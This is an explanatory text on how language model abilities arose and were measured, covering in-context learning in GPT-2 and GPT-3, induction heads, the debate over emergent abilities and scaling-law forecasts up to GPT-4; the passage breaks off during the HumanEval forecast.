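Wang's team trained its humanoid to reach a goal, and the humanoid did so in an unexpected way, by vaulting the wall. Language models surprised their designers by doing tasks they had not been trained to do. From 2017 to 2020, OpenAI trained a series of networks solely to continue text. The 2017 network tracked whether a product review was favourable, GPT-2 could translate a little, and GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

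### One unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is usually a single character. The network had only one layer, whose 4,096 units held a running summary of the text so far. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

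The team then tested whether this summary contained a review's sentiment, meaning whether the writer was pleased. They ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a weighted sum of the 4,096 values to the labels, using a method that sets as many weights as possible to zero. One unit stood out, and a simple cut-off on it correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a collection of film reviews. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%.

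With the unit's value fixed at +1, the network generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated mostly complaints, with some praise mixed in. The unit therefore affected the text the network generated, which a correlation with the labels could not have shown.

Radford and his co-authors chose product reviews because they were looking for sentiment, but they didn't know whether predicting single characters would be enough to produce it. They suggested that sentiment is useful for predicting the rest of a review, which would explain why the network tracks it. They called it "an open question" why sentiment ended up so neatly in one unit. The ability was also narrow, since the same network did poorly at judging whether two picture captions had similar meanings.

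### Tasks in ordinary web pages

A network trained on more varied text might learn more tasks. Some web pages quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a network that predicts such pages well must be able to translate some French. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) offered this idea as "speculation" and tested it. They trained four transformers on 8 million web pages. The smallest had 117 million parameters, and the largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

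Adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article prompted GPT-2 to summarize it. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, compared with 15.0 without the hint. The hint helped, but the summaries were barely better by this measure than three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 21.0.

For translation, the prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, far below the 33.5 of the best system also trained without translated examples. Even so, Radford and colleagues wrote that the result was "surprising to us", because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. They then found about 10 megabytes of French left in the 40 gigabytes of text.

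OpenAI wrote in its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it expected such scores to rise with more computation and data.

### Eight models, one loss

Brown and colleagues tested that expectation by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is usually called GPT-3. They kept GPT-2's architecture, except that attention in every other layer covered only nearby tokens. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. The loss was the usual one for predicting the next token, with no term that rewarded arithmetic or following examples.

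The usual practice at the time was to train a finished model further on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt, a method called in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The parameters do not change, so whatever the model gains from the examples does not carry over to the next prompt.

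In one test, the model had to restore words after some letters had moved from one end to the other. Here is a prompt of that kind, with three examples instead of the 100 in the real test:

```
ondsec = second
rdenga = garden
lyinevitab = inevitably
etmark =
```

The correct continuation is "market". In the addition tests, the models were given 50 solved questions before a new one, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with few-shot prompts.

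| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA | Moved letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 26.5 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 51.6 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 57.5 | 27.7 |
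| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 37.9 |

Accuracy on the trivia and moved-letter tasks improves steadily with model size, while accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% for the first six models and then rises sharply. The last step in the table is a thirteenfold increase in parameters, while most of the others are roughly twofold, so the final jump would look less steep on a chart that spaced the models by size.

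GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that look no harder. It restored words spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time, and it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3 seems to have done more than memorise sums from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 often got answers wrong by failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns, but a model that only recalled answers would have needed to memorise most of the million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000 to score 80%.

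Memorization was harder to rule out on published benchmarks. A programming error had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore set aside every question that shared a long run of words with the training data and scored the rest separately. Most scores hardly changed. Two fell by about 3 percentage points, and the paper marks those with an asterisk.

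### What was unexpected

GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of in-context learning, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that this ability would improve with size, as the loss does. In-context learning itself was therefore not the surprise. The loss also fell as Kaplan and colleagues' power law predicted, with only small deviations over another hundredfold increase in computation.

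The hypothesis did not specify how strong the effect would be or which tasks it would cover. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples as "surprising" and mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling" the model and its data.

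One simple way to try to forecast the scores at 175 billion parameters from the smaller models is to draw a straight line through the results at 1.3 and 13 billion, with size on a logarithmic axis, and extend it.

| Task | Straight-line forecast (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved letters | 43 | 37.9 |
| TriviaQA | 86 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | over 100 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 17 | 80.4 |

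The line comes fairly close for moved letters and overestimates performance on trivia. It correctly puts two-digit addition close to solved, but completely misses the jump in three-digit addition. This is a crude method applied with hindsight, and a forecaster in 2020 might have found a better one. Researchers still argue about whether such jumps are real or come from the way the tests are marked.

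It was also unclear how much the models were learning from the examples and how much they were only recognising tasks they had met in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately used "in-context learning" for both. The balance seems to depend on the task. GPT-3 restored 3.7% of the words with moved letters when the prompt contained only an instruction, 21.7% after one example and 37.9% after 100, so it apparently learned something from the examples. For two-digit addition, it scored 76.9% without any examples.

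### Getting more out of a trained model

In 2022 researchers found that existing models could solve much harder problems if the prompt encouraged them to write out their working. Suppose an example in a few-shot prompt asks how many rolls a baker has left after selling 37 from 5 trays of 12. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 23. In chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced that year, the example also includes the steps: 5 trays of 12 make 60, and 60 minus 37 is 23. The model then tends to write out steps for the new problem too.

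Wei and colleagues tried this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM solved about 18% of them with ordinary examples and 57% with worked ones. Later editions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also describe a simpler method from Kojima and colleagues that needs no examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on another set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

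The parameters were the same in each comparison, so the models could already solve these problems, but the ordinary prompts had failed to elicit this ability. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show a capability through prompting, access to tools or light further training.

In the GPT-3 paper, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 15.4% of two-digit additions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 73.0% with one, but only 55.5% with fifty. On a test that requires supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples. Rewriting the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions lowered its score to 72.5% with one example but raised it to 86.4% with several. With several examples in this format, the smallest model's score fell from 42.7% to 22.0%.

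A tester who tried only the first prompt on the 13-billion-parameter model would have concluded that it could hardly add. A low score is evidence only about the prompts tested. Repeated failure with many good prompts makes it more likely that the capability is missing, but doesn't prove it. Brown and colleagues also did no further training on GPT-3 for individual tasks, so their results give only a lower bound on what it could do.

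Successes also have to be interpreted carefully, because a prompt can supply part of the skill. Worked examples show the model a method, so some of the credit for PaLM's 57% belongs to the people who wrote them. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so success with that prompt is better evidence that the model already had the skill. Further training is the hardest case to interpret, since it can add a skill as well as reveal one.

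### Induction heads

None of this explains how a network with fixed parameters can learn from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and each word is one token, the head finds the earlier "cat" and predicts "sat".

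1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the position's list of numbers. The list at "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" searches for positions with a record of "cat" coming before them. The best match is "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" from there, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

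Once "sat" is part of the text, the same steps lead to "on", and they repeat until the end of the sentence. The mechanism works equally well for a phrase of invented words, because it depends on which word follows which in the prompt, not on anything the model has learned about cats. In a standard transformer it takes at least two layers, since the second head needs the records the first one makes.

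Olsson and colleagues had much stronger evidence for small models than for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads destroyed most of this advantage. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the heads formed earlier in training, and in-context learning improved earlier too. For their larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, the main evidence was that induction heads formed during the same short period early in training in which in-context learning improved sharply. Something else that developed during that period could have caused the improvement.

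Later researchers did remove induction heads from bigger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models had to learn the pattern in artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way of doing part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

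Researchers now also have a theory of how induction heads form, though only for a simplified transformer and a minimal task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training can change the network's parameters in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, which gives a forecast of when an ability will appear that nobody had for GPT-3.

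### The training data

Whether a network develops such a mechanism also depends on its training data. If the same few words followed "cat" in every text, a network could store them in its parameters and predict the next word without using the rest of the prompt. Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by training transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels while varying how the characters were distributed.

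In-context learning appeared when the data contained many rare characters and was bursty, meaning that a character turned up several times in one sequence and rarely elsewhere. Letting the same character have different labels in different sequences also helped. Ordinary text has similar properties. For example, an unusual surname may appear many times in one article and in no other. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop the ability, so the data alone was not enough. These were small networks working with images, and the experiment doesn't show how much each property of web text contributed to GPT-3's in-context learning.

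### More than copying

Exact copying explains only part of what GPT-3 does with a prompt. In the letter puzzle above, "etmark" has not appeared before, so the model has no earlier continuation to copy. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in general. The heads might do this by matching similar patterns as well as identical ones. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes this looser rule, under which a new A makes B more likely if a pattern like A followed by B has appeared earlier.

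Other researchers found that a small set of attention heads uses the examples to produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in open models, including GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two kinds are distinct, although heads that score highly as one also tend to score highly as the other. Removing each kind in turn showed that few-shot performance depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Induction heads appeared early in training and function-vector heads later, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

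*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of head, the symbolic induction head, which continues an abstract pattern. If the examples are "dog, tree, dog" and "lamp, spoon, lamp", a next group that starts "chair, river" should end with "chair". An ordinary induction head can't predict this, because "river" hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. The paper finds that symbolic induction heads help cause the correct answers and that their output can be regarded as a function vector.

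Together these mechanisms partly explain how a model identifies a task from examples, but they explain much less about how it then performs the task. A function vector for addition would trigger addition in GPT-3, but the procedure for carrying a 1 has to be elsewhere in the network.

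## Sudden jumps in ability: the dispute over emergence

Other teams found jumps like the one in GPT-3's three-digit addition, and in 2022 researchers started calling them emergent abilities. They have disagreed ever since about whether the models themselves change suddenly or the jumps appear only on the charts.

### One definition, two claims

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On prompted tasks, this means the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. Chance is 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test and close to zero when the model has to write the answer itself. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the results of smaller models.

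Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that calling an ability emergent combines a claim of sharpness, that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, with a claim of unpredictability, that nobody can foresee the model size at which this will happen. Either can be true without the other. A child becomes able to reach a shelf suddenly, once she is tall enough, but a growth chart predicts fairly well when that will be. An ability could also improve gradually at a rate that nobody foresaw.

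In physics and philosophy, emergence often means that a whole has a property its parts lack. A roomful of gas has a temperature, for example, although no single molecule in it does, and physicists can calculate that temperature from the molecules' motion. Even the minus-sign network, with its four parameters, has a property that is emergent in this older sense, though not sudden or unpredictable. It can remove the minus sign from any number, which neither of its two units can do alone.

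The two senses are easy to confuse because Wei and colleagues traced their definition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments test how scores change with model size, so they don't address that question.

### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

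Much of the evidence comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers put together its 204 tasks. Wei and colleagues counted 210 tasks and examined how OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM model families did on them. Two members of the team sorted the tasks by hand.

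| Pattern as models grew | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | simple arithmetic, unit conversion |
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | unscrambling words, identifying irony |
| Near chance at every size | 45 | checkmate in one move, sudoku |
| Anything else, such as noisy or worsening scores | 40 | movie recommendation |

The sorters had no numerical rule for "near chance", and the team acknowledged that the labels could be subjective. The team listed one task, about the periodic table, as improving smoothly, but Schaeffer and colleagues show it as an example of a published emergent ability. *Emergence* (2025), a work on emergence across the sciences, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition, such as water freezing, "concrete and rigorous". That praise seems too strong, because the sorters classified the tasks by eye.

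Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the model in which each of the 67 abilities appeared.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 8 |
| PaLM | 8 | 3 |
| PaLM | 62 | 14 |
| PaLM | 540 | 25 |

This is weaker evidence of sharpness than it looks. PaLM came in only three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, and the largest GPT-3 model was thirteen times as large as the next largest. A gradual rise can look sudden if nobody trained a model in between. The same problem affects another 44 abilities on Wei's list, all topics in the MMLU exam. They appeared in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the next smaller Chinchilla had 7 billion parameters.

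The evidence of unpredictability is stronger. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task jumped, and they had expected more jumps in arithmetic and mathematics than they found. Abilities also did not appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored no better than chance, despite using more computation in training. The reason may be that PaLM's training data included more code and more languages than LaMDA's, but separating the effects of all the differences between the models would have been too expensive.

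Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed the test on word meanings because of its architecture or its next-token training, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. This expectation turned out to be wrong when PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. It was an informal guess rather than a serious forecast, but it came from people who had built GPT-3 and knew it well.

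### The measurement objection

Schaeffer and colleagues, all at Stanford University, argue that a family of models can improve steadily and still produce a chart with a jump. Their argument has four steps:

1. As models grow, the loss on each token falls smoothly, for example along a power law.
2. The probability of getting a token right is *e*^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a point is the probability for one token raised to the power *L*.
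4. Small test sets record a very low success rate as zero, and researchers have results for only a few large models.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a test has 100 questions, each with a ten-token answer that counts only when every token is right, a model that gets 60% of tokens right has a 55% chance of scoring zero, assuming its errors are independent. A tester could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all. As the model's per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, its success rate on whole answers rises from 11% to 90%, although it makes only about two fewer mistakes per answer.

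Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single token, because an answer earns credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct one's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

#### Arithmetic

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they counted only exact answers, the models seemed to learn the longer sums suddenly. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

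They also generated more test questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as step 3 implies. This is the strongest result in the paper because it tested a numerical prediction that could have failed.

However, OpenAI offered access to only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues had found the jump in three-digit addition between 6.7 and 175 billion, and tests on these four models can't show how performance changes within that range. Brown and colleagues also tested a model with 13 billion parameters, which allows a rough check. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score.

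| Parameters (billions) | Three-digit additions right (%) | Implied accuracy per digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 18 |
| 2.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 6.7 | 0.9 | 21 |
| 13 | 8.4 | 44 |
| 175 | 80.4 | 93 |

The rise is much gentler in the last column, but it still has a bend. Accuracy per digit hardly changes while the models grow fivefold, then doubles when their size doubles. Many of the sums have four digits, but assuming four gives a similar bend. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are not really independent. The marking therefore seems to account for a large part of the jump in addition accuracy, though perhaps not all of it.

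#### BIG-bench

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that compares the total change with a typical step:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical change from one size to the next

The score is negative if the lowest result comes after the highest. The typical change is the square root of the median squared change. A model family with results of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets 50 / 10 = 5, and one with 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60 gets 60 / 1 = 60.

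Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics for scoring answers, at most five showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-sorted list, over 92% of the emergent abilities came from two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact matching. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics.

In a more direct test, the jumps in LaMDA's performance on some tasks disappeared when those tasks were marked by Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right option.

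#### Vision networks

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to jump when they had to get several in a row right.

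These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

### What the smooth measures miss

One reply is that people often need exact success. Quanta Magazine reports Wei's view that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, and an accountant has little use for a total with three correct digits out of four. This is a good reason to care about the jump, but Schaeffer and colleagues could accept it without changing their position, because the need for exact answers does not show whether the model itself changed suddenly.

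Wei and colleagues' own measurements raise a harder problem for the objection. They had calculated LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, and it fell even among the small models whose scores were stuck at chance, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account. But on the three tasks where the model had to write its answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the score jumped. Loss is a continuous measure, so the marking can't have produced the elbow.

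On the other three tasks, which were multiple-choice, the loss fell for both right and wrong answers, and the two losses separated only around the model size where the score rose. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models make less extreme predictions, and a confident mistake greatly increases the loss. For example, a model that puts 99% on one of two options at random has a higher average loss than a model that puts 50% on each, although neither is better at identifying the right answer.

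| Model | Right answers (%) | Average loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on a random option | 50 | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 50% on each option | 50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Lower is better in the last two columns, so the second model looks like a clear improvement although it has learned nothing about the answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth progress on the Brier score could have come from the same effect, and the test by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't rule that out.

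Another of Wei and colleagues' arguments is weaker. They found that jumps remained on three writing tasks under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is also a sharp metric. In its usual form, it gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because a nonzero score requires a matching run of four words.

More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, disputes the claim that the jumps vanish, citing further evidence of them under continuous metrics. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, had already told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain "even when you have one-step predictions or use continuous metrics".

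### Loss instead of size

Model size may be the wrong measure to plot ability against. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher model but used a similar amount of computation because it trained on more text. Wei and colleagues therefore also plotted MMLU scores against how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles. In these two model families, prediction error closely followed the amount of computation, so plotting scores against either one produced similar charts.

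Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same kind of data. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, and the thresholds remained under continuous metrics. If this holds generally, the choice of metric can't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. The finding also makes abilities somewhat easier to forecast, since loss follows a regular curve. But forecasters still need to know the threshold, and the obvious way to find it is to train a model that crosses it.

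Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested how the loss could fall smoothly even if abilities arrive suddenly. In their account, predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they called quanta, and larger networks learn more of them. Suppose a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that learning the most useful skill lowers the loss by 1, the second most useful by ¼, the third by 1/9, and the *k*th by 1/*k*².

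| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 |
| 200 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.0025 |

Each doubling of the number of skills halves the remaining loss, which is a power law, even though the network learned each skill abruptly. A task that depends only on skill 150 would go from failure to success between the first two rows. A task that needs skills 20, 90 and 350 would succeed only after the network had learned all three, though partial credit might reveal some progress before that.

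On this account, the smooth average and the sudden abilities are both real. Schaeffer and colleagues call it a very interesting hypothesis that needs more study. The hypothesis would not by itself make abilities predictable, because a forecaster would also need to know which skills a task requires and when a network will learn them.

### Different runs, different jumps

Most companies train a large model once at each size, so a chart of their results has one point per size. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting values. Runs of the same size could split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of runs that learned the task changed gradually, but with only one run per size, the improvement could look either smooth or sudden.

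Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of producing a certain ability in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 80% in a large one. A company that trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing the ability appear at the medium size and stay, and the same chance of seeing it appear only at the large size. The jump is real in that one model can do the task and another can't, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on luck, so no curve fitted to single runs could predict it exactly. Researchers can't easily check how much this matters for the largest models, because training one dozens of times would be too expensive.

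Estimates of a threshold therefore need a lot of evidence. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested whether four models could combine facts from different parts of a set of documents. They estimated a threshold at about 50 billion active parameters (those used for each token). They called this estimate "highly speculative" because none of their models had more than 13 billion and the fit relied on one result from earlier work. Their comparison of two Meta models is better evidence of how much size matters. Used on its own, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 5 of 15 problems, while the older Llama 2 with 13 billion solved 1. The test was small, but its result agrees with the earlier PaLM results on size.

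The idea that an ability is tied to a particular model size has held up poorly. There is good support for the claim that some published jumps resulted from how answers were scored, but little support for the broader claim that all of them did. Steele and Katz describe the debate as ongoing.

The original examples are now out of date. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that new models score so close to the maximum on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks, that the test no longer separates them well. Wei and colleagues had called the tasks that no model could do "prime candidates for future emergence". They were right about several, such as tracking shuffled objects, but they had not predicted when models would become able to do them.

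### Smooth in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves for models that already existed. A forecaster has to choose the measure before seeing the results, extend the curve to a model nobody has trained, and convert the predicted score into the kind of success people care about. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

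Even a good forecast of accuracy per token can leave the success rate on whole answers very uncertain. Suppose someone predicts that the next model will get 95% of tokens right, give or take 3 percentage points. If every token must be right, the success rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82% for ten-token answers, and from 0.02% to 13% for 100-token answers.

Many useful tasks have no single correct string of tokens. A working program, for example, can be written in many ways, so a model's chance of producing one isn't simply the product of the probabilities of particular tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues sensibly recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, but they did not use them to forecast the score of a model that had not yet been trained.

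## GPT-4: forecasting a model before training it

OpenAI could not tune GPT-4 by trial and error because the training run was too large to repeat with different settings. Instead, it developed its methods on small models and used their results to forecast GPT-4's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, one of the model's loss and one of its success at writing short programs. Both were close to the actual results, and GPT-4 is the best-known case of designers predicting part of a large model's performance.

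### A formula for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues' power law related the loss to the number of parameters, assuming ample training text. Developers also need to know what happens when text is limited. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula with a term for each:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*

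*L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that come from the fit.

- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- *A* / *N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B* / *D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

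Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / *D*^0.3658

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,915, and raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 27,737.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Value |
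|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | *E* | 1.8172 |
| From limited size | 482.01 / 5,915 | 0.0815 |
| From limited text | 2,085.43 / 27,737 | 0.0752 |
| Total | | 1.974 |

A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Unlimited parameters and text would lower the perplexity only to about 6.2. The calculation extends the curve well beyond the data, which came from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens.

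### More parameters or more text

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so if the number of operations is fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. These three models would need the same amount of computation.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
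| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

With a good split, a developer could match the loss in the last row using a little over half the computation, even though the differences look tiny.

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training text as training compute increases. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues write that Kaplan's recommendation led to early language models being under-trained. They cite later work that traced the disagreement to details of method, such as whether researchers counted the embedding table and whether they tuned hyperparameters separately for each model size.

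Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula also contained a mistake. Its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla and the paper's two other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 usable results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found two causes. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

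The error also affects forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla instead of 1.974, and the difference is a third of the loss that more parameters and text could remove.

Researchers are still changing the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new version. In one large collection of training runs, its error was about a third of the standard formula's for models larger than those used to fit the formulas, but the two did about equally well on the most distant forecasts.

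### OpenAI's forecast of the loss

If developers always split their budget in the best way, the number of parameters and the amount of text both follow from the amount of computation, *C*. The formula then needs only one variable, and OpenAI used this version:

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *c* is the unavoidable loss and *b* is negative. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants would make *b* about −0.18, so ten times the computation would remove about a third of the avoidable loss. OpenAI fitted its own constants to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It then forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that had been kept out of the training data.

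OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results. It reports "high accuracy" and shows this on a chart, but gives no figure for the error. It also kept the model's size and the amount of computation secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

A forecast like this works only if the small and large models train in comparable ways, so OpenAI designed its methods to behave predictably at different sizes. Details of training can matter a great deal. In tests of small models, Lourie and colleagues reduced the squared error of their forecasts by 98% by letting the learning rate fall towards the end of training. But they warn that small errors in a fit add up when it is extended to much larger models.

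### OpenAI's forecast of coding success

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that an average over problems followed an approximate power law, where α and *k* are positive constants:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / *C*^*k*

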